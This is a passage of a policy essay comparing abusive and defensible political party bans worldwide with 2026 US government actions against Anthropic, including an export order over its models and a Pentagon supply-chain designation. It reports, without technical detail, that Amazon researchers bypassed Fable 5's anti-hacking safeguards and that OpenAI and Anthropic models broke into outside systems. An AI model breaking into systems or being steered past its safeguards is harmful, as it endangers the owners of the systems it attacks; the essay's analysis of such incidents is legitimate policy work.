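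German judges have since refused twice to ban the neo-Nazi National Democratic Party. In 2003 they closed a case against it after learning that many of its inner circle were working for the security services, which would not name them. The state had therefore been helping to produce the evidence it was relying on. In 2017 the court found the party antidemocratic but too weak to ban.

Turkey has the clearest record of repeated misuse. Its constitution protects the "indivisible integrity" of the nation, and its law on parties extends this to forbid "the creation of minorities". ARTICLE 19's *3rd Party Intervention in the HDP closure case before the Constitutional Court* (2023), a brief by human rights groups opposed to the latest closure case, counts 19 dissolutions since the early 1990s. Six of the eleven parties it names represented Kurdish interests. After each of those bans, the Kurdish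 movement founded a new party, which prosecutors then targeted.

Lawyers for HADEP, one of the Kurdish parties, alleged that the chief prosecutor had acted on a decision of the National Security Council, on which the army's commanders sat. The European Court of Human Rights recorded this in *HADEP and Demir v. Turkey* (2010) as the party's allegation, not as a finding.

In 2008 a Turkish prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve the governing AK Party, an offshoot of the banned Welfare Party. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reports in its *Opinion on the Constitutional and Legal Provisions Relevant to the Prohibition* (2009) that ten of the eleven judges agreed the party had become a focus of activities against secularism. Six voted to dissolve it, one short of the number needed, so the court cut its public funding instead.

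In 2010, the AK Party proposed a constitutional amendment that would have required parliament's permission for party closure cases, but the article fell three votes short. The chief prosecutor therefore kept the power to bring these cases, and in 2021, with the AK Party still in office, used it against one of the party's opponents. He asked the court to close the HDP, the main pro-Kurdish party, and to bar 451 of its members from politics. The court sent back the first indictment because it did not meet legal standards, and the prosecutor filed another within three months.

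Spain had strong evidence against Batasuna, the political wing of the Basque separatist movement. The Supreme Court found that the party belonged to a strategy run by ETA, an armed group that had been killing people for decades. Parliament had passed a new law on parties in 2002 with Batasuna in mind, and a Spanish legal scholar whom Botelho and Garoupa cite suggested calling it the "Statute to Outlaw Batasuna", but the law punished support for violence, not separatist opinions.

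The governing conservatives had also agreed the law with the Socialists, their main opponents. This makes a partisan motive less likely, although both parties were rivals of Basque nationalism, and the Basque Nationalist Party voted against the law even though it competed with Batasuna for votes. The ban changed who governed the Basque Country. In the 2009 regional election, about 100,000 people spoiled their ballots in protest, and the Socialists, with conservative support, took the regional government from the nationalists for the first time. Even a well-founded ban can therefore bring its supporters to power, so their gain alone does not prove that the ban was a pretext. Spain's constitutional court allowed a successor party, Sortu, to register in 2012, after ETA had ended its campaign.

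In Thailand the grounds for banning parties were often technical. In 2006 generals overthrew Thaksin Shinawatra's government, abolished the constitutional court and created a tribunal. The tribunal dissolved his party, Thai Rak Thai, for electoral fraud and cleared its main rival the same day. In 2020 the restored constitutional court dissolved Future Forward, a young opposition party that had won more than six million votes, because it had borrowed money from its leader. Bourne and Casal Bértoa would have excluded that case because it concerned party finance. They say such grounds can be used to push out opponents, but that this was rare in the cases they examined. The Thai cases suggest that a count using their definition would miss a lot of abuse elsewhere.

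Future Forward's successor, Move Forward, won the most seats in the 2023 election. The court dissolved it the next year, ruling that its campaign to have parliament soften the law against insulting the monarchy was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order.

Cambodia's government was the most successful at using a ban to remove a legitimate rival. The National Rescue Party had won about 44% of the vote in local elections in June 2017 and had a real chance in the national election due in 2018. In November 2017, the Supreme Court dissolved the party at the interior ministry's request and barred 118 of its politicians from politics for five years. The presiding judge held a senior post in the ruling party, which went on to win all 125 seats in the 2018 election.

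A large party's support usually survives a ban. Supporters of the Welfare Party and Thai Rak Thai had a winning party again within five years, but Cambodia's opposition did not, because the government prevented any real successor from forming. Governments that want a ban to last therefore restrict people as well as organisations. In Turkey, founders and members whose acts or statements led to a party's dissolution may not found or join another party for five years. As the previous section noted, an AI developer without chips cannot start again under a new name, so a government would not need to restrict its people as well.

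### What Strasbourg required, and how late

*Political party bans* (Baraník, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the three tests that the European Court of Human Rights applies to a ban. The ban must have a basis in a law precise enough for a party to foresee its effects. It must pursue one of a closed list of aims, such as public safety or the rights of others. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it meets a "pressing social need" and is proportionate. Almost all the argument is about the third test, since a government can nearly always name a legitimate aim.

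The first major ruling concerned Turkey's United Communist Party, which the Turkish court had dissolved in 1991 for having "communist" in its name and for encouraging separatism. According to a summary on the legal research site Lexploria, the party was dissolved before it could begin its activities, so the only evidence was its constitution and programme. The European Court of Human Rights held that a name alone could not justify dissolution without concrete evidence that the party was a real threat. It also held that a state may not hinder a party merely for wanting to debate the situation of part of the population by democratic means.

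But the court upheld the ban on Turkey's Welfare Party (Refah in Turkish), even though it removed the country's most popular party. It found that speeches by the party's leaders and members committed the whole party to a system in which religious law would govern some citizens, and that the party had not ruled out force. The party had also been in a position to carry out its plans, which the judges thought made the danger "tangible and immediate". Some scholars reject the ruling. Botelho and Garoupa cite one who thinks Turkey misused militant democracy to protect a corrupted version of secularism.

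In the Batasuna case, the judges found that the Spanish courts had reached a reasonable conclusion after a detailed study of the evidence. They considered the party's links with ETA a threat to democracy, given Spain's long experience of terrorist attacks. Together, the three rulings require evidence of what a party has done or is in a position to do, and they give more latitude to national courts that have examined such evidence carefully.

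The European Court of Human Rights' *Political parties and associations* (2022), a summary of its case law, lists seven rulings on the dissolution of Turkish parties. The court found a violation in six and upheld only the Welfare Party ban. The list is not exhaustive, so the court may have found more violations.

| Turkish party | Dissolved | Strasbourg ruling | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Communist Party | July 1991 | January 1998 | 6 years 6 months |
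| Socialist Party | July 1992 | May 1998 | 5 years 10 months |
| Freedom and Democracy Party | July 1993 | December 1999 | 6 years 5 months |
| People's Labour Party | July 1993 | April 2002 | 8 years 9 months |
| People's Democracy Party (HADEP) | March 2003 | December 2010 | 7 years 9 months |
| Democratic Society Party | December 2009 | January 2016 | 6 years 1 month |

The average delay is almost seven years. A politician banned for five years would have served the full ban before any of these rulings came. The judgments could not restore lost seats or rerun an election. They also did not prevent further bans, since Turkey dissolved two of these parties after Strasbourg had ruled against it several times. Outside review did much to establish which bans were wrong, but it gave the parties little protection.

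The threat of a ban can also end a party before a court rules. The founders of the Freedom and Democracy Party dissolved it themselves while the case was pending, because a dissolution order would have barred them from similar work in other parties. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation. A count of court orders alone would omit a party that gave up early.

Not all six cases were wholly invented. In the last, the court accepted that a state might have good reason to act against a party that failed to distance itself from local leaders' statements apparently supporting terrorism. But it found that dissolving the entire party was too severe for a failure with limited effects. Turkish judges could have cut the party's state funding, as they had done with the AK Party only a year earlier. They dissolved the Kurdish party instead, and the same-facts test raises at least some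 doubt about their reasons.

### The Venice Commission's guidelines

The Venice Commission's 1999 *Guidelines on the Prohibition and Dissolution of Political Parties and Analogous Measures* would permit fewer bans than the Strasbourg court does. They allow a ban only on parties that advocate violence or use it to overthrow the democratic order. Wanting to change the constitution peacefully is not grounds for a ban. The Commission also says that before going to court, a government should assess whether the party is a real danger and whether a milder measure would be enough.

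Germany's test does not meet this standard, since the constitutional court can ban a nonviolent party for its aims if the party has some prospect of achieving them. The difference matters most for a party that plans to dismantle democracy by winning elections and passing laws, because the guidelines do not allow a ban until it turns to violence, which may be too late. The advantage of the guidelines is that violence is easier to prove than intention. But a government can still allege links to terrorists, as Turkish prosecutors did with one Kurdish party after another, so much depends on who judges the evidence.

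Greece's constitution does not allow the dissolution of parties, so the country took a milder measure against the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn. After the party entered parliament and its members attacked people, prosecutors charged its leaders with ordinary crimes. In 2020, seven years after the first arrests, an Athens court convicted them of running a criminal organisation under the cover of a party. The convictions required proof of specific crimes, which would be hard to invent against a harmless party.

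The later *Guidelines on Political Party Regulation*, written jointly by the Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring body, require that an independent court make any decision to dissolve a party. Israel's experience supports this rule. Before an Israeli election, a committee made up mostly of party representatives can disqualify lists, and the Supreme Court has overruled it on both sides of politics, readmitting the racist Kach party in the 1980s and later a candidate from the Arab party Balad. France is an exception to the guidelines, since its government dissolves parties by decree and a court reviews the decree only if someone challenges it.

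There is more disagreement about who should be allowed to start a case. Rijpkema, whose safeguards the previous section described, wants a prosecutor at some distance from politics. The Venice Commission took nearly the opposite view in its 2009 opinion, treating the decision to seek a ban as political by nature. It observed that in many countries, including Germany, political bodies make that decision, not prosecutors. Turkey's chief prosecutor could act alone, and the commission concluded that no other European state would have allowed a case like the one against the AK Party.

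Both are right about different targets. A political filter protects a majority party, which will not apply to ban itself, but it does not protect a small opposition party that everyone in government dislikes. A prosecutor independent of politicians might protect that small party, but might also serve a faction in the army or the courts, as many Turks believed in 2008. Requiring both the politicians and the prosecutor to agree would be safer, but it would add delay when the danger is real.

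### Moldova, Romania, Germany and Bangladesh

Recent cases are harder to classify, partly because several of the targets were probably dangerous. Moldova's constitutional court banned the pro-Russian Șor party in 2023 at the government's request. Its founder had fled abroad to escape prison for his part in the theft of about $1 billion from Moldovan banks. The authorities then pursued parties they regarded as its successors or fronts for the same money. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2025, the electoral commission removed another pro-Russian party, Heart of Moldova, from the ballot after a court restricted its activities.

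Defenders point to large-scale vote-buying with Russian money, and argue that a ban is useless if the same people can return under a new name. Critics reply that excluding a party two days before a vote leaves no time for a serious appeal, and that this exclusion helped the governing party, which kept a slim majority. The Venice Commission's *Amicus curiae brief* on successor parties in Moldova accepts precautionary limits on a party's activities in principle, but only in narrow and truly exceptional circumstances. The limits must be tied to proceedings against the party and supported by reasons that show strict necessity. That seems to me the right standard, but the timing of the exclusion in September 2025 made it very hard to check whether the authorities had met it.

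Romania acted against a candidate and an election rather than a party. In December 2024, two days before the presidential runoff, its constitutional court annulled the first round, which the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had won. The court acted on its own initiative, four days after confirming the first-round result. The electoral bureau later barred Georgescu from the rerun.

Defenders of the court's annulment cite intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign and Georgescu's declaration that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Its critics included Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate due to face him in the cancelled runoff. The Venice Commission warned soon afterwards that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, because voters cannot examine it. Another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round of the rerun in May 2025 and then lost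 the runoff. Georgescu's voters still had a candidate to vote for, which makes the decision look less like the removal of a whole political camp.

Germany is debating whether to ask its Constitutional Court to ban the far-right AfD. The domestic intelligence service classified the party as confirmed extremist in May 2025, then suspended the label while the party challenged it in court. The AfD had come second in that year's federal election with about 21% of the vote, so it clearly has the potential influence that the court found lacking when it declined to ban the National Democrats in 2017. Supporters of an application, including the Social Democrats, who voted in June 2025 to prepare one, say that the constitution provides this remedy for exactly such a case and that waiting could make it unusable.

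Opponents of a ban include Friedrich Merz, the conservative chancellor, who said it looked to him too much like getting rid of political competitors. Others fear that the party could present a failed application as proof of its good character, or that it could gain support as a martyr. Baraník reports that ban proceedings have often brought marginal parties publicity and let them blame the establishment. That evidence is less relevant to a party that already has millions of voters, though banning such a party would leave many more people without representation. On the record so far, the strongest argument for letting the case go forward is that the German court has shown it will reject an application.

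Bangladesh had much less protection. Mass protests drove out Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, and in May 2025 the interim government that replaced her banned all activities of her party, the Awami League, under an anti-terrorism law. The ban was to last until a tribunal had tried the party and its leaders. The election commission also suspended the party's registration. There was a serious case for acting, since United Nations investigators estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died in the crackdown on the protests, most of them shot by security forces.

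But the same investigators had advised against banning parties, because this would disenfranchise a large part of the electorate. The government changed the law to allow the ban, then imposed it by executive order before any court had convicted the party of anything. Some of the loudest calls for the ban came from a new party, founded by student leaders of the protests, which planned to run in the next election. Days before it fell from power, the Awami League had used the anti-terrorism law to ban an opponent, the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. The interim government lifted that ban within a month and later used the same law against the Awami League.

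### Telling an abusive ban from a defensible one

The most defensible bans are based on conduct that a court could examine. Spain had evidence of ties to an armed group that was still killing people, whereas Turkey's case against the United Communists was based on the party's name and programme. The penalty should also be proportionate to the offence. A loan from a party's leader may deserve a fine, but it is a poor reason to ban a party with six million voters.

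A second sign of a court's independence is that it has refused bans sought by people who might have influence over it. Germany's constitutional court rejected a request from the government and both chambers of parliament in 2003, and another from the upper chamber in 2017, so any future ban would carry some weight. A single refusal is weaker evidence. Turkey's constitutional court spared the governing AK Party by one vote in 2008, then dissolved a Kurdish party the following year. Refusals that protect a weak and unpopular party are better evidence, because a court may spare a strong one out of fear.

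By these standards, the bans on the Socialist Reich Party and Batasuna are defensible, while those on Future Forward, Move Forward, the Cambodian opposition and most of the Kurdish parties were abuses. The bans on the German Communists, the Welfare Party and the Awami League fall in between. The danger in these cases was real at some point, but reasonable people disagree about how imminent it was or whether a ban was the right response.

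All of this assumes that the court is independent. Baraník writes that impartial judicial proceedings prevent parties from destroying their opponents on their own. That is a fair description of most of the European Union, but not of Cambodia, where a ministry applied for a ban under a statute and the country's highest court granted it. Thailand's court heard evidence and published reasons, but the 2017 constitution, written under military rule, required its judges to win the approval of a Senate that the generals had picked. Both bans could pass a checklist that required a legal basis, a hearing, stated reasons and a court decision.

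A faction can also expand the powers of a court it already trusts. In 2025 Georgia's parliament, which the Georgian Dream party controls, changed the law on party bans. According to Transparency International Georgia, the constitutional court can now ban a party that substantially repeats the aims or activities of a banned one, and may consider who its members and candidates are. Defenders of Moldova's party bans make much the same argument about successor parties. The two rules are similar, but they differ in whether the courts are independent and whether the original charge was true, which can't be judged from the text of a law.

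A captured court can therefore satisfy every formal rule, so an outsider has to check who appointed the judges and whom they have ruled against over the years. In Turkey, the pattern of rulings became clear only after the court had dissolved several parties. A court or tribunal reviewing orders against frontier AI developers would hear far fewer cases, so its bias could do most of its damage before there were enough rulings to prove it.

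## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

The US government issued its first order against a frontier model on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, one week after a customer sued, and no court ruled on the order. Anyone judging it has to rely on the two sides' accounts, reporting that relies heavily on unnamed sources, and how the government treated Anthropic's competitors.

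### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

Ten days before the restriction, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The framework would let developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of hacking ability.

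Trump added that nothing in this section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covered only that section. Elsewhere the order preserved every power agencies already held under other laws, and it gave companies no right to enforce its terms in court. On June 9 the law and policy journal Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any permitting scheme without plausible statutory backing. Three days later the Commerce Department invoked an existing statute, and no court blocked the action.

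### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix software flaws. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected.

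Some officials were already alarmed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off one such company when the government asked.

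Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. At about 1 p.m. the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

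The restriction also applied inside the United States, because the Commerce Department treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. It therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that evening it shut off both models worldwide, even for Americans, whom Lutnick had not barred from using them.

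On June 26 he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

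Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to new models and significant computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier work, and nothing public shows that officials demanded it in return for lifting the order. But a company whose main product is offline will find it hard to refuse such requests. Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's public explanation that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers could not test their own models against that standard.

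### Was using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, the same kind of private notice that the department sent Nvidia about chips in 2022. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials use these letters fairly regularly to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

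Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing that risk. But the regulation is about particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against foreigners everywhere.

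The bigger novelty was treating remote access as an export. A Fable 5 user sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back, while the model's weights stay on those servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

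The government had some arguments in reply, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which may cover some of a model's answers, such as those that would help an adversary mount a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers, so the legal question depends on the technical dispute about the safeguards.

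Officials could also point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers to copy some of that model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program inside the United States as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. On these arguments, a narrow order about dangerous outputs might have survived in court, but the order Lutnick sent probably went beyond his powers.

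### Could a court have stopped it?

American companies normally challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set it aside if it is arbitrary or lacks support in the evidence. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from this review and from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule.

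A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the statute does not allow it, but such cases are hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown a clear breach of the statute. The government may also show a judge classified evidence that the company never sees, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action*. The Act therefore leaves a company some room to dispute whether a power exists, but very little to dispute the facts, which were the main point of disagreement over Fable 5.

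Other departments did not have to check the decision either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but that the bureau does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter.

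The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, which sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order vacated. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

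The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). That question remains open, so the department can send the same kind of letter again. A short order is hard to challenge because the government can usually withdraw it before a judge decides.

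### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government's case starts from Anthropic's own repeated warnings that the hacking skills of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release. Only Fable 5's safeguards, therefore, kept those skills from the public. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past those safeguards, and described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act, that the government had issued the order reluctantly, and that it had nothing to do with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Officials said they had first spent hours asking for cooperation. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* added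 that the government had told Anthropic in advance that this release would be the first test of the June 2 order.

Anthropic argued that the danger was ordinary. It said the bypass had uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything, and said that it received a demand to withdraw the model on the first call but no details of the problem. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to bypass, so the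 same standard would stop almost every new release.

Anthropic has the better evidence about what this bypass unlocked, because it named the models it tested and other people can repeat the tests. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the original and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

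But officials also worried that someone would find a broader bypass, which would give the public the abilities of Mythos 5. Tests of a narrow bypass cannot show how likely that was, so a cautious official could reasonably have wanted a pause while experts investigated. That concern would justify an order lasting a few days more easily than one lasting 18, and it does not explain why the government gave Anthropic so little detail about a problem it wanted fixed.

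### Amazon's part

Amazon had several interests in the outcome. It supplies Anthropic with cloud computing, sells access to Anthropic's models, and makes competing models. It had also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire.

Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its researchers promptly reported the bypass to Anthropic, and that Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials urged him to speak to Bessent. According to the same sources, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other laboratories. Axios' sources described a more deliberate approach, saying that Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share its report. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its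 security advice and that it does not discuss the details. Anthropic confirms that the order came after the government discovered the Amazon report, but Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

There is little sign that Amazon set out to harm a competitor. It stood to lose a lot of money if Anthropic failed, and it later joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. But Amazon still had a conflict of interest, and no rule required it to disclose this or gave Anthropic a chance to answer the report before officials acted on it. At least five other companies also called senior officials before the shutdown, according to Axios. It did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any were competitors with no money invested in Anthropic.

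### Would an ally have received the same order?

Whether the order passes the same-facts test depends on the reason for it. If the reason was the behaviour in Amazon's report, the order fails, because other companies' models could do the same things and stayed on sale. An administration official gave Axios a different reason, that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws supports this. If that was the reason, nobody could apply the test until a competitor had a comparable model, and none did in June.

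The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a possible comparison. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

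OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also had to wait, which counts against the theory that the government was simply persecuting Anthropic. The government still treated Anthropic more harshly, because its order came after launch and customers lost a product they were using. Officials can answer that OpenAI agreed when they asked. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which officials accused of refusing, so its agreement is weak evidence that the request was voluntary.

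The following month, OpenAI models attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic, by contrast, had said in June that it knew of no bypass of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. No order against OpenAI over the attack has become public. OpenAI could have received a secret one, since is-informed letters are private, but Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter within four days, and customers would almost certainly have noticed if OpenAI had withdrawn a model. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that state laws did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that the industry had no formal process for such incidents.

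The difference may have causes other than favouritism. An export control limits who may use a model, which does little to stop a model from breaking into other systems on its own. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and no public order followed those either. The government therefore looks inconsistent more than consistently hostile to one company. It acted within about a day on a possible danger but issued no known order after real intrusions.

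Hostility toward Anthropic may still have contributed to the June order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it and presented it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. If Anthropic had sued for retaliation under the *Mt. Healthy* rule, that remark would have helped its case, but the government could have cited the delay to GPT-5.6 as evidence that it would have acted anyway.

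### The unpublished framework

A White House official said that the government had met the August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, several large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reviewed it in Washington. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn its details.

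Some of the contents leaked. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art", and that it left out open models, whose weights anyone can download. One source later summed up the definition as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". A developer cannot be sure whether such a rule applies to it, and outsiders cannot apply the same-facts test because they don't know what level of ability is supposed to trigger a review.

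Critics on the left and right have made similar objections. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It fears that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with one from a company the president's family has invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would not know if either happened under a secret process.

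The libertarian Cato Institute opposes formal licensing but thinks this arrangement may be even worse, because a licensing law would at least require published reasons and allow appeals. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued as early as June that the executive order had turned out to be an involuntary approval regime. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from both sides wanted the framework published. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the companies that knew the rules were mostly big ones.

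The White House maintains that participation is voluntary. Some secrecy is also arguably reasonable, because attackers could learn from a published hacking test which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. OpenAI, despite its complaint, described the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability" while the government worked out a repeatable process. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and an informal arrangement can change faster than a statute. These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the thresholds, but they don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take, or how a company can object.

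Kessler also gave critics their best evidence that the framework is not really voluntary. When Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that the government was by then also deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called this voluntary too, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

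The administration had still not published the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a developer that took part could still share its models with other governments.

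## What happened when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

Three months before the June export order, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which shut the company out of defence work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation against a critic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The courts split partly because the statutes are worded differently and partly because they disagreed about how closely to question the government's reasons.

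### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance. Throughout this period Anthropic's terms forbade the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

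In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Pentagon officials held that they, not a private company, had to decide which uses were safe.

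Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The military could keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

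The paperwork followed on Monday, March 2, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, produced a four-page risk memo. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. OpenAI had announced its own supply deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so a competitor gained from the exclusion, whether or not it had sought it. Some employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

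### What the two statutes require

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from tampering. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives federal agency heads a similar power over information technology.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from, or otherwise manipulate covered technology |
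| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required first, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| What officials can forbid | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Agency contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
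| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

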